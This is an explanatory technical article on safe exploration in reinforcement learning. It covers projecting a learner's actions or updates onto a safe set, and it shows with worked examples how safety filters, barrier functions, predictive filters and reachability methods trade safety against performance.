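# Safe exploration by projection onto a safe set, and what it costs in performance

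## What does it mean to project a learner onto a safe set?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. On a physical machine some of these actions can do damage, and safe exploration is the problem of learning without causing any. Projection is a common solution. Whenever the learner proposes an action outside a set that engineers have established as safe, the machine carries out the closest action inside the set instead. Another version applies the same correction to changes in the learner's decision rule rather than to single actions. Either way, the learner can't always do what it chose, so it may end up with less reward than it could have had, or take longer to reach the same reward. How much reward it loses depends a good deal on what it is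 compared with.

### How a reinforcement learner learns

At each time step $t$ the system is in a state $x_t$, such as the position and speed of a robot. The learner picks an action $u_t$, the system moves to a new state $x_{t+1}$, usually with some randomness, and the learner receives a reward $r_{t+1}$. (The letters $x$ and $u$ come from control theory; many machine-learning papers use $s$ and $a$.) The learner's policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can be deterministic, giving one action per state, or stochastic, giving a probability distribution from which the learner draws an action.

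The learner's target is the return, the discounted sum of all rewards still to come:

$$g_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later has about a third of the weight. The performance $J(\pi)$ of a policy is its expected return, and the learner searches for the policy with the largest $J$. Control engineers often minimise a cost instead, which is the same problem with the sign flipped.

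Most methods use an intermediate quantity, the action-value function $Q_\pi(x,u)$, which is the expected return from taking action $u$ in state $x$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The learner has to estimate $Q$ from experience, typically with a neural network called the critic. The estimate for the current state and action should equal the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next state and action, so each training step reduces the squared difference between the two.

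The policy is usually a neural network too, with parameters $\theta$, and the learner improves it by small steps uphill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size. For a deterministic policy the gradient, in the form that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\, \nabla_u Q(x,u)\right]$$

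The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The slope of the critic gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise the return, and the other factor converts that direction into a change of parameters. Stochastic policies use a different form of update, which makes an action more probable if it did better than the policy's average in that state and less probable if it did worse. The difference between $Q$ and that average is the action's advantage. Methods that train a policy and a critic together are called actor-critic methods.

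To find out how good an action is, the learner has to try it or something close to it, and its policy is close to random at the start of training. In a simulator, a crash only means a reset. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* that the same freedom on real hardware can harm the robot, the plant or people working nearby. The risk is greater because learning takes many trials. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning without a model of the system as data hungry and list its intrinsic guarantees as "none".

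Penalizing crashes doesn't solve this, because the learner has to crash to discover the penalty. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, trained a standard learner on simulated driving tasks in which every violation ended the episode and so forfeited all later reward. The learner eventually avoided violations, but their total number levelled off only as training converged, by which time a real vehicle would already have been damaged.

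### Safe now and safe later

Suppose the safety requirement is an inequality, $h(x,u) \le 0$, which must hold at every step. A filter that only blocks actions that violate this inequality fails on any system with momentum.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but no action available to it can prevent the collision. They also work through a case in which a vehicle at distance $d$ from a wall can brake at a maximum rate of 1 in suitable units. Stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2$, so the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2d}$. At distance 2, a vehicle with speed 2 can stop exactly at the wall. At speed 3 it needs a distance of 4.5, so it can no longer avoid the collision, even though it satisfies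 the constraint until impact.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) therefore separates the constraint $h$ from the safe action set $\mathbb{S}(x)$. Satisfying $h(x,u) \le 0$ means that the system is safe now, while choosing an action from $\mathbb{S}(x)$ means that it can still be kept safe at every later moment. A projection needs $\mathbb{S}(x)$.

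It may look as though checking membership in $\mathbb{S}(x)$ requires looking infinitely far ahead. The concept that avoids this is the controlled-invariant set: a set $\Omega$ of states, all of them satisfying the constraint, such that from every state in $\Omega$ some available action keeps the system in $\Omega$. In the braking example, the states with speed at most $\sqrt{2d}$ form such a set, since full braking never leads out of it. Given $\Omega$, the safe action set is

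$$\mathbb{S}(x) = \{u : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega\}$$

This is a one-step check. If the system starts in $\Omega$ and every action comes from $\mathbb{S}(x)$, the next state is also in $\Omega$, where by definition another safe action exists, so the system stays in $\Omega$ forever. In the interior of $\Omega$, the learner's choice of action is mostly unrestricted. For the vehicle moving at exactly $\sqrt{2d}$, the only safe action is full braking.

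Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest controlled-invariant set inside the constraint, written here as $\Omega^*$. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible for systems with many state variables, so engineers use a smaller invariant set that they can verify. The learner then can't take some actions that are in fact safe.

### The closest safe action

With $\mathbb{S}(x)$ in hand, the projection is a small optimisation problem, which the controller solves at every step. The learner proposes $u$, and the system executes

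$$u^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{v \in \mathbb{S}(x)} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - u \rVert^2$$

A proposal already inside the set is its own closest point, so it passes through unchanged. Any other proposal moves to the boundary.

In a simple case, the action has two coordinates and the safe set is the square where each coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the learner proposes (3, 0.5). Projection finds the safe action $v$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}[(v_1-3)^2 + (v_2-0.5)^2]$. Each coordinate appears in its own term, so we can treat them separately. The closest safe value to 3 is 1, and the second coordinate is already within bounds, so it stays at 0.5. The executed action is therefore (1, 0.5), at distance 2 from the proposed one. For a box like this, projection just clamps each proposed coordinate $u_i$ to $\max(-1, \min(1, u_i))$, which many controllers do anyway to stay within motor limits.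 Sets with slanted or curved boundaries, or with coordinates that constrain each other, need a solver.

The projection in this example ignores the reward and picks (1, 0.5) because it is the nearest safe action, whether or not it is a good one. It also maps (5, 0.5) and (100, 0.5) to the same point as (3, 0.5), so quite different proposals have identical consequences for the learner. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

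The definition requires a single closest point, which exists if the set is closed and convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its members. Markgraf and colleagues assume convexity and consider the assumption mild because engineers usually build convex inner approximations anyway. This is a fair description of practice, but requiring convexity can rule out safe actions. For example, a car heading for an obstacle can often pass it on the left or on the right, while driving straight on is unsafe. The safe steering angles then form two separate ranges, and a convex safe set can include angles from only one of them.

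Projection is one kind of safety filter, a mechanism that passes safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. Some other filters replace unsafe actions with a fixed recovery manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft's ground-collision system took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, as it would have done whatever the pilot had last commanded. A projection would change the pilot's command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft safe.

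### Projecting the update instead of the action

One can also project the policy instead of the actions. Chow and colleagues develop both versions, calling them *a*-projection for actions and θ-projection for parameters. In θ-projection, the learner computes an unconstrained gradient step, then moves to the nearest parameters whose policy satisfies the constraint, or an approximation of it that is simple enough to solve. Chow and colleagues measure distance by how much the policy's distribution over actions changes, because equal changes to two different weights of a neural network can have very different effects on behaviour.

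Action projection happens at every control step, in a space with one dimension per control, and the filter has to stay in place after training. Parameter projection happens once per update, in a space with one dimension per network weight. The resulting policy runs without a filter, so its safety depends entirely on whether the update was correct.

A separate matter is what "safe" means. In the strict sense, which Oh and colleagues adopt, the probability of ever entering a failure state must be exactly zero. A large part of the reinforcement-learning literature uses a weaker requirement, the constrained Markov decision process. There each step carries a safety cost $c$ as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected total within a budget:

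$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)\right] \le d$$

If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, costs are not discounted, and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes once in a hundred runs is within the limit. That may be sensible for a warehouse robot that bumps into shelves, but it isn't for an aircraft. The two requirements coincide when the budget is zero, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero with probability 1.

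Much of the work pairs action projection with strict safety and parameter projection with budgets, but this pairing is not necessary. Chow and colleagues use both kinds of projection to enforce a budget on expected cost, and they claim safety throughout training only up to the errors of their learned approximations.

### Where the lost return goes

Suppose now that a projected learner has finished training and collects less than the best policy imaginable. The shortfall can have quite different causes, and separating them takes four policies. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy of all, safe or not, and $\pi^*_{\text{safe}}$ the best among those that never violate the safety requirement. Let $\pi^*_C$ be the best policy inside the safe set $C$ that the engineers actually built, and $\pi_\infty$ the policy that the system executes once training has settled. Then

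$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\infty) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{constraint}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*_{\text{safe}}) - J(\pi^*_C)}_{\text{small safe set}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*_C) - J(\pi_\infty)}_{\text{projection}}$$

This is trivial algebra, since the intermediate terms cancel, but it is useful because no term can be negative. Shrinking the collection of permitted policies can't improve the best one in it, and the executed policy belongs to the smallest collection.

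In one example, the task is a single decision with reward $10 - (u_1-3)^2 - (u_2-0.5)^2$. Actions are safe when both coordinates are between −1 and 1, but the engineers could verify safety only for the smaller square between −0.5 and 0.5. The learner's proposal has stalled at (2, 0.1).

| Policy | Action | Reward | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all | (3, 0.5) | 10 | |
| Best safe | (1, 0.5) | 6 | 4 (constraint) |
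| Best inside the set used | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.75 | 2.25 (small safe set) |
| Executed after training | (0.5, 0.1) | 3.59 | 0.16 (projection) |

The total loss is 6.41, of which a better learning algorithm could recover only 0.16. A better model of the system, or more computation spent on the safe set, could recover 2.25. The remaining 4 comes from the safety requirement itself and can't be recovered without accepting unsafe actions. These proportions depend on the numbers chosen for the example. The safe action closest to the best action is also the best safe action here because the reward falls off equally in all directions, but this is not true in general.

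The loss from the constraint depends on the task. Markgraf and colleagues give examples at both ends of the range. In one, a quadrotor has to balance at a resting point that is safe, so the best action is often safe too and the constraint causes little or no loss. In the other, a vehicle has to reach a goal that always has an obstacle somewhere between it and the start. The best actions for this task are usually unsafe, and the best safe action is on the boundary of the safe set.

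If $\pi_n$ is the policy that the system executes after $n$ steps of training, then $J(\pi^*_C) - J(\pi_n)$ typically starts large and shrinks, settling at the loss from the projection. Slower learning makes this take longer but doesn't add a fourth term to the sum, so two learners can end at the same return after very different amounts of training. (Regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with a stated best policy, combines the projection loss with the effect of slow learning.) If an experiment has a fixed number of training steps, it is easy to mistake one for the other. On a task of driving to a goal among obstacles, Oh and colleagues found that a method with a limit on expected cost had a substantially lower return than its competitors after the same number of training steps, but caught up when they trained it for longer.

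*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists several problems with this family of methods: biased gradients, slow convergence, suppressed exploration, overly conservative policies and feasible sets that may be empty. Overly conservative policies mostly result from a small safe set. Biased gradients can worsen the policy the learner ends up with, so they count as an effect of the projection. Suppressed exploration could reduce performance permanently or only delay learning. An empty feasible set is a more fundamental failure because the projection then has no solution.

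### Better or worse than what?

Much of the disagreement over whether safety reduces performance comes from measuring against different optima. An engineer who reports that a robot became slower once it had a filter is comparing it with the unfiltered robot, and the slowdown may come entirely from the constraint. Oh and colleagues, who argue that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent", compare with the best safe policy, which excludes the loss from the constraint. They also assume a filter that permits every safe action, so there is no loss from a small safe set. Their theorem is only about the loss from the projection, or from whatever other replacement the filter makes, so it can hold for a robot that became slower once it had a filter.

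This does not resolve every disagreement. Oh and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues among those who see hard constraints as limiting performance. Gros and colleagues also measure against the best safe policy, so the difference here is in how the learner is trained. They warn about the performance lost when a learner is trained as though the projection did not exist. They say the size of this loss depends on the problem, but do not estimate it.

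Experimental baselines also need scrutiny. Oh and colleagues report that their filtered learners matched or exceeded unfiltered ones, but the standard unfiltered learner's episode ended whenever it hit something. Under that rule a collision rarely increases total reward, so the best safe policy probably performs about as well as the best policy overall, and there was little loss from the constraint to detect. On a task where cutting through the forbidden region yields more reward, an unfiltered learner free to do so would outperform any safe policy, however well the safe learner had trained.

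## Where does the safe set come from, and what does a set that is too small cost?

A car that is 10 m from a wall and can brake at 5 m/s² can drive at up to 10 m/s and still stop in time, since stopping from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2a)$. Suppose the engineers who build its safety filter can only guarantee 4 m/s², because tyres wear and roads get wet. The filter must then limit the car to $\sqrt{2 \cdot 4 \cdot 10} \approx 8.9$ m/s, about 11% less, even on a dry day with new tyres. Learning can't recover the difference, because the filter replaces the action whenever the policy outputs 10 m/s.

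The ratio between the two speeds is $\sqrt{4/5}$ at any distance, but the loss in return depends on the task. If the car starts at the highest permitted speed and has to reach the wall quickly, braking all the way takes 2 seconds at 5 m/s² and 2.24 seconds at 4 m/s². If another rule already limits the car to 8 m/s at that point, the cautious figure does not reduce the return there.

Uncertainty about the brakes can make the safe set small, and so can the method used to construct it. The main methods differ a lot in what engineers must know beforehand and what the controller must compute at each step.

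### A safety layer learned from random actions

An early method gets by with very little knowledge of the system. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had in mind plants such as data-centre cooling, where operators have logs of past behaviour but nobody can write down the policy that produced them. The method tracks a safety signal $y(x)$, such as a temperature, which must stay below a limit $y_{\max}$. A neural network $g$, trained on logged transitions, predicts how the next value responds to the action:

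$$y(x_{t+1}) \approx y(x_t) + g(x_t)^\top u_t$$

The network takes the state and returns one number per control. The prediction can therefore depend on the state in a complicated way, but in the action it is a straight line. This puts all the safe actions on one side of a flat boundary, and the projection onto such a set has a closed form:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{y(x) + g(x)^\top u - y_{\max}}{g(x)^\top g(x)}\right), \qquad u^{\text{safe}} = u - \lambda\, g(x)$$

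For example, suppose a room is at 24 °C and the limit is 25 °C. One unit of the first control adds 1 degree and one unit of the second adds 2, so $g = (1, 2)$. The learner proposes (2, 2), which gives a predicted temperature of 24 + 2 + 4 = 30, 5 degrees over the limit. Dividing this excess by $g^\top g = 5$ gives $\lambda = 1$, so the executed action is (2, 2) − (1, 2) = (1, 0), with a predicted temperature of exactly 25. The calculation takes a few lines of code and no solver.

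With several signals, the layer computes a $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest correction. This is exact if no more than one constraint is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for a robot among obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is nearest. In a corner, a correction away from one wall could push the robot through the other. Dalal and colleagues saw no trouble near corners in their experiments. Where this might be a problem, they suggest modelling the distance to the nearer of the two walls as a single signal.

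The layer only looks one step ahead, which is not enough for a system with momentum, so it starts correcting some distance before the real limit. In one pair of simulated tasks, the learner set the velocity of a ball, in one dimension or three, and had to follow a target without leaving the interval or cube from 0 to 1. The layer used limits of 0.1 and 0.9. In the other pair, the learner steered a spaceship by its thrusters through a corridor of width 1 or inside a diamond-shaped arena, and the layer used a margin of 0.05 from each wall. The method gives no rule for choosing the width of the margin and no proof that a given width suffices.

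After pre-training on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, the learner with the safety layer had no violations in any of ten runs on any of the four tasks. Dalal and colleagues compared it with the same learner given a penalty for approaching the walls instead. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, and a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation at every width. The safety layer also led to higher returns and faster learning, and only the learner with the safety layer found a useful policy on the spaceship tasks.

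These tasks couldn't have revealed much performance loss from a small safe set. In three dimensions the margin removes 49% of the cube's volume, but the targets appeared only between 0.2 and 0.8 on each axis, so the ball had no reason to enter the excluded part. The count of zero violations also leaves out the pre-training episodes, in which the agent took random actions until it hit a limit or the time ran out.

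### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the hand-picked margin with a calculation. It is a function $b(x)$ that is zero or positive on a controlled-invariant set and negative outside. For the car, $b$ can be the distance that would remain after a full stop: $b = d - v^2/(2a)$. The filter then limits how fast $b$ may fall:

$$\dot b \ge -\kappa\, b$$

The condition allows $b$ to drop quickly when it is large, far from danger, but not to drop any further once $b = 0$. In many mechanical systems the action is a force that enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition is a linear inequality in the action. The projection then minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. This is a quadratic program, and standard solvers handle small ones fast enough for real-time control.

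The constant $\kappa$ affects how many safe actions the filter allows. If $u$ is the car's braking, the condition is $u \ge a(1 - \kappa b/v)$. At 10 m from the wall and 8 m/s, with the true value $a = 5$, the car has $b = 3.6$ m to spare. With $\kappa = 1$ per second, the filter makes it brake at 2.75 m/s² or more, although its speed is well below the limit of 10 m/s. With $\kappa = 5$, it may accelerate at up to 6.25 m/s². Larger values exclude fewer safe actions but delay braking, so a controller that updates only every tenth of a second, for example, may overshoot.

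Engineers need the equations of motion and a valid $b$, which is the harder of the two to find. If $b$ is badly chosen, the system can reach a state where no available action satisfies the condition. In *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, Lin and Xu (2026) note that a common variant adds a stability requirement to the same quadratic program, which can leave no feasible action when constraints conflict or the model is highly uncertain.

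### Predictive filters

A predictive filter checks safety by planning at each step, so it doesn't need a formula that covers the whole state space. The controller searches for a plan of $N$ actions whose first action is as close as possible to the learner's proposal. The predicted states must satisfy the constraint throughout and end in a terminal set, a small region that engineers already know to be invariant. For the car, this can be the set of states in which it is standing still. The controller executes the first action and plans again. If the next search fails, it can follow the rest of the old plan, which ends in the terminal set.

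The method comes from model predictive control, which steers a system by repeatedly optimising a short plan. The robust version requires the constraint to hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. Small errors accumulate over the plan, so later predicted states must stay further from the limits. If the first plan exists and the disturbances stay within the bound, the system remains safe at all later times. The method needs a model, an error bound and a terminal set, and the controller optimises over $N$ actions, whereas the barrier filter optimises over one.

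A short plan makes the safe set smaller. If the car's plan can last only 1 second and must end at a standstill, the car can't go faster than 5 m/s, even with 10 m of free road and brakes that could stop it from 10 m/s in that distance. A 2-second plan raises the limit to 10 m/s. More computation therefore recovers some return here, without any new knowledge about the car. A larger terminal set would do the same.

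The model is often the main limitation. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* that predictive filters have relied on models from first principles or on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an error estimate to each prediction. They think this limits the size of system the filters can handle, and they develop a version for neural-network models.

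### Reachability and robust invariant sets

Reachability analysis goes after the largest invariant set itself. It begins with $\Omega_0$, all states that satisfy the constraint now, and removes states in rounds:

$$\Omega_{k+1} = \{x \in \Omega_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } \Omega_k\}$$

The first round removes the states from which a violation can follow in one step whatever the controller does, the second removes those from which one can follow within two steps, and so on. Each round accounts for any disturbance in the assumed range, so if a round removes nothing, the remaining set is robustly invariant. Stopping too soon leaves a set that is too large and therefore unsafe.

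Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time form of this calculation. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest future safety margin under the best control and the worst disturbance. If the model is accurate, this produces the least restrictive set of any method here. At run time the controller only evaluates a stored function. Lin and Xu observe that filters based on reachability usually switch to a backup controller instead of projecting.

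The calculation done beforehand limits the method. A grid with 100 points per state variable has $10^8$ cells for four variables and $10^{12}$ for six. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) avoids both the grid and the model by training two neural networks on data, one for the safety value and one for its derivatives, and building a quadratic program from them. The paper proves that the learned values converge to the true ones in the exact setting. Networks fitted to finite data have approximation errors, which carry over to the filter.

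### What a convex approximation leaves out

When the true safe action set is too complicated to compute, Gros and colleagues suggest an inner convex approximation. "Inner" means that the approximation contains only safe actions, though it may leave some of them out.

Suppose a car's tyres can deliver 5 m/s² in total, in any horizontal direction, before the car skids. The safe combinations of braking and cornering then form a disc of radius 5. The disc is convex, but its boundary is curved, and a quadratic program needs straight edges. The simplest choice is a square inside the disc, with separate limits of 3.5 m/s² on braking and on cornering. The square excludes straight-line braking between 3.5 and 5 m/s², which is safe. If the filter assumes a maximum braking of 3.5 m/s², the highest speed it allows 10 m from the wall falls from 10 to 8.4 m/s. This is a bigger loss than the one from doubtful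 brakes, even though the grip is known exactly.

An octagon covers 90% of the disc where the square covers 64%, and with a corner pointing straight ahead it keeps the full braking power, but it needs eight inequalities instead of four. Simple shapes cover a smaller share of the safe set as the number of controls grows. The largest cube inside a ball fills 37% of it in three dimensions and only 6% in six. The excluded volume is a poor measure of the lost return, because the loss is zero if the best safe action lies inside the cube in every state.

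### Enlarging the set as the model improves

The car records its deceleration each time it brakes. If the engineers can establish from these records that the deceleration never falls below 4.7 m/s², the permitted speed at 10 m rises to 9.7 m/s, which recovers most of the lost 11%. But the learner may only collect data inside the current set, and the useful data are about actions just outside it.

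*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) presents an algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, that enlarges the safe set in rounds. Each round begins by training seven neural networks to predict the next state. Their predictions agree where the networks have seen plenty of data and tend to differ where they haven't, so the spread marks out a region in which the model is trustworthy. The algorithm then trains a filter entirely in simulation on this model, counting an exit from the trustworthy region as a failure, just like a crash. Next, a control policy learns on the real task for 40,000 steps with the filter in place. The new data improve the model, the trustworthy region grows, and the next filter can be less restrictive.

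The filter is trained by reinforcement learning. In each state it outputs a vector $z$ of length at most 1, which defines a flat boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. The direction of $z$ sets which side is allowed, and its length sets how much of the action range is cut off. For a single control between −1 and 1, an output of 0.75 allows only actions of 0.5 and above. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step inside the safe and trustworthy region and a penalty of 100 for leaving it. A small penalty on the length of $z$ discourages needless restriction.

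Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a cart balancing a pole has to drive to position 4.1 on a track that ends at 4.8, without letting the pole tilt by more than about 24 degrees. In the second, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six controls has to walk fast while keeping its torso within limits on height and angle. The comparison included PPO-Lagrangian, which is trained to keep the expected number of failures low; DH-RL, which learns a filter by interacting with a simulator; and Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based learner with no safety mechanism.

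On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per training run and the highest return of the three safe learners. On the walker, its return was about equal to that of PPO-Lagrangian. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the others. Infoprop-Dyna had the highest return throughout, but the gap between it and Dyna-SAuR includes both the loss from the constraint and the loss from a safe set that is too small. No run used the exact safe set, so the two losses can't be separated.

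One of their ablations better isolates how a set that is too small affects return. They removed the penalty on restrictive filters and changed nothing else. On the cart task, the filter still prevented failures well, but the return was lower because the filter ruled out more actions than it needed to. On the walker, the filters also became overly restrictive and the final return fell.

How well the enlargement works depends on the task. The cart's initial data lay far from the goal, so the trustworthy region had to expand a long way, and the return rose as it did. On the walker, the region grew less and the return stagnated, which Eisele and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation in high-dimensional systems. Even on the cart task, the region stayed too small, because the model was accurate well outside it.

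Dyna-SAuR starts from existing data collected without any safety constraint, 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The failure counts exclude this phase for all methods, and the two safe competitors had equally long pre-training, so the comparison is fair. But if a real robot had no suitable log from earlier operation, running it for 4 million unprotected steps would be a serious problem.

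*Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning from MPC Guidance to Learned Regulators* describes how fixed predictive filters often cause conservative behaviour that hinders learning, and adds a second learner that tunes the filter's constraint parameters during operation. In *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues combine a learned linear model with a barrier condition that looks several steps ahead, and report significantly fewer violations in high-dimensional systems. Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive safety filter available, since even a perfect learner can only reach the best policy inside its safe set.

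### When the model is wrong

Now suppose the filter assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s², but the road only allows 4. The car is moving at 10 m/s when it is 10 m from the wall, brakes fully from there, and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The projection worked correctly, since each executed action was the closest point in the assumed safe set, but that set was wrong. A competent engineer therefore errs on the low side when estimating the braking and accepts the 11% loss of speed, because an overestimate can lead to a collision.

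If a filter has no error bound, its safety proof fails at the first step where the real next state differs from the predicted one. A robust filter's guarantee holds as long as the real state falls within a predicted range. Outside that range there is no guarantee, though the system may still have some margin left. Engineers can widen the range to be safer, but doing so shrinks the safe set.

Learned models rarely come with a proven range of accuracy. Eisele and colleagues compared their cart model with the true dynamics on a grid of states, and every tested state and action in the trustworthy region had a one-step prediction error below 0.01. This is good evidence for the cart, but it covers only sampled points of the simpler task. Their definition of safety is also weaker than the strict one, since it requires only a high probability of avoiding failure over a limited number of steps. They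 explain that unbounded random noise rules out any guarantee for all later times.

Average accuracy can also be misleading. Dalal and colleagues tried pre-training data in which each episode repeated one random action throughout, instead of drawing a new action at every step. The model fitted these data better, but the safety layer built on it performed worse. A filter needs correct predictions for the unusual actions a learner proposes near a limit, and those actions may be rare in the data behind the average.

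Correcting a model during operation can leave the system outside the new safe set. Suppose the car is doing 9.5 m/s at 10 m from the wall when a sensor detects water on the road, and the assumed braking drops from 5 to 4 m/s². The speed limit at that distance is now 8.9 m/s, so the car is already outside the new set. No available action brings it back in time, so the projection has no solution. Full braking is the obvious fallback, but if the road really is that slippery, the car still hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

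## Is the safe action closest to the best action also the best safe action?

When the best action is unsafe, the closest safe action is often not the best safe one, even if the safe set contains exactly the safe actions and the learner has correctly identified the best action in each state. The return can fall slowly in one direction from the best action and steeply in another, so a safe action farther away can have a higher return.

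### Maximising inside the set

Q-learning is the simplest setting for this question, because it has no separate policy network. The learner estimates the action-value function $Q$ and takes the action with the highest estimate. Gros and colleagues compare two ways of making such a learner safe. The first finds the highest point of $Q$ over all actions and projects it onto the safe action set. The second only ever searches inside the set:

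$$\pi^{\text{safe}}(x) = \arg\max_{u \in \mathbb{S}(x)} Q(x,u)$$

The second method provably gives the best safe policy if $Q$ is correct for all safe actions. A better safe policy would need, in at least one state, a safe action with a higher $Q$ than the one this method picks, but the method already picks the safe action with the highest $Q$.

The two methods choose the same action whenever the action with the highest $Q$ value is safe. When it isn't, they generally choose different ones, and Gros and colleagues conclude that projection is unsuitable for Q-learning.

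They also point out that the learned $Q$ may be wrong outside the safe set. A learner behind a filter only executes safe actions, so it never observes what unsafe ones return. Its estimates for unsafe actions are extrapolations, and the peak that the filter projects onto the safe set may not exist in the true $Q$.

### An example with two controls

In some state, the preferred action is (1, 1). Write $d_1 = u_1 - 1$ and $d_2 = u_2 - 1$ for the deviations from it, and suppose

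$$Q(x,u) = Q_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_1^2 + 9 d_2^2\right)$$

A deviation in the second control therefore reduces performance nine times as much as an equal deviation in the first. An action is safe if $u_1 + u_2 \le 0$, so the preferred action exceeds the limit by 2.

Plain projection splits the correction equally between the two controls and executes (0, 0), for a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 9) = 5$. The best safe action puts most of the correction on the first control, where it adds less to the loss. At the optimum, a little more correction to either control must raise the loss by the same amount, so $d_1 = 9 d_2$. Together with $d_1 + d_2 = -2$, this gives $d_1 = -1.8$ and $d_2 = -0.2$. The action is then (−0.8, 0.8), and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(3.24 + 0.36) = 1.8$.

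So the safety limit accounts for 1.8 of the 5 lost, and the projection for the other 3.2. Plain projection does worse when the second control is steeper. With a factor of 99 instead of 9, it loses 50, while the best safe action loses just under 2.

Extrapolation error can increase the loss further. Suppose the learner's $Q$ is correct inside the safe set but has a false peak outside it, at (3, 1). Projecting that point onto the safe set gives (1, −1), with a loss of 18. Searching inside the set still gives (−0.8, 0.8), because the search never uses the false estimates.

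### Projecting every step

Projection can still find the best safe action if the learner uses it repeatedly. The learner starts from a safe action, takes a small step uphill on $Q$, projects the result, and repeats from the projected action. In the example, the slope of $Q$ at (0, 0) is (1, 9), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.1, 0.9), which exceeds the limit by 1. The projection takes 0.5 off each control and gives (−0.4, 0.4). Repeating this gives (−0.6, 0.6), then (−0.7, 0.7), and each repetition halves the remaining distance to the best safe action, (−0.8, 0.8).

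The outcome is quite different if the learner instead stores its unprojected proposal and projects only the action it executes. The table shows both versions starting from (0, 0) with the same step size.

| Steps | Projected action stored: executed | Loss | Proposal stored: executed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 5.00 | (0, 0) | 5.00 |
| 1 | (−0.40, 0.40) | 2.60 | (−0.40, 0.40) | 2.60 |
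| 2 | (−0.60, 0.60) | 2.00 | (−0.40, 0.40) | 2.60 |
| 4 | (−0.75, 0.75) | 1.81 | (−0.33, 0.33) | 2.91 |
| 10 | (−0.80, 0.80) | 1.80 | (−0.17, 0.17) | 3.76 |
| 50 | (−0.80, 0.80) | 1.80 | (0.00, 0.00) | 4.98 |

When the proposed action is stored, the learner climbs towards the unsafe peak at (1, 1). The executed action improves at first because the steep second control settles early, but further training makes it worse.

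When the projected action is stored, the process stops where the gradient of $Q$ points out of the safe set, perpendicular to the boundary. This happens at (−0.8, 0.8), where the gradient is (1.8, 1.8) and the projection cancels the whole step. At (0, 0), part of the gradient runs along the boundary, and the projection keeps that part of the step.

This works if $Q$ is concave in the action, the safe set is convex and the steps are small enough. If $Q$ has several peaks, the process may stop at a lower one. A neural network policy also poses a practical problem, because it uses the same weights in all states and so can't store a corrected action for just one. For this case, Gros and colleagues derive a separate correction to the policy gradient.

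### When the closest action is the best one

If there is a single control, the safe set is an interval, and $Q$ falls on both sides of its peak, the safe action closest to the peak is always the best safe action. The correction can only go in one direction, and $Q$ falls all the way along it.

The same is true of a box of separate limits on each control, if the controls contribute to $Q$ independently. The projection clamps each control to its own limit, which is also the best safe value for that control, so the example would then lose nothing to the projection, despite the factor of 9. Projection loses performance when a safety limit makes one control's range depend on another's, or when the controls interact in $Q$.

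Plain distance also depends on the units of the controls. Suppose the engineers in the example had expressed the second control in units a third as large, so that the preferred action is (1, 3). The projection in these units is (−0.8, 2.4), which is (−0.8, 0.8) in the old ones. The closest safe action is now also the best safe action, although nothing about the machine has changed. An engineer who combines a steering angle and a braking force in one distance has to choose their relative scale anyway, and that choice may deserve more care than it usually gets.

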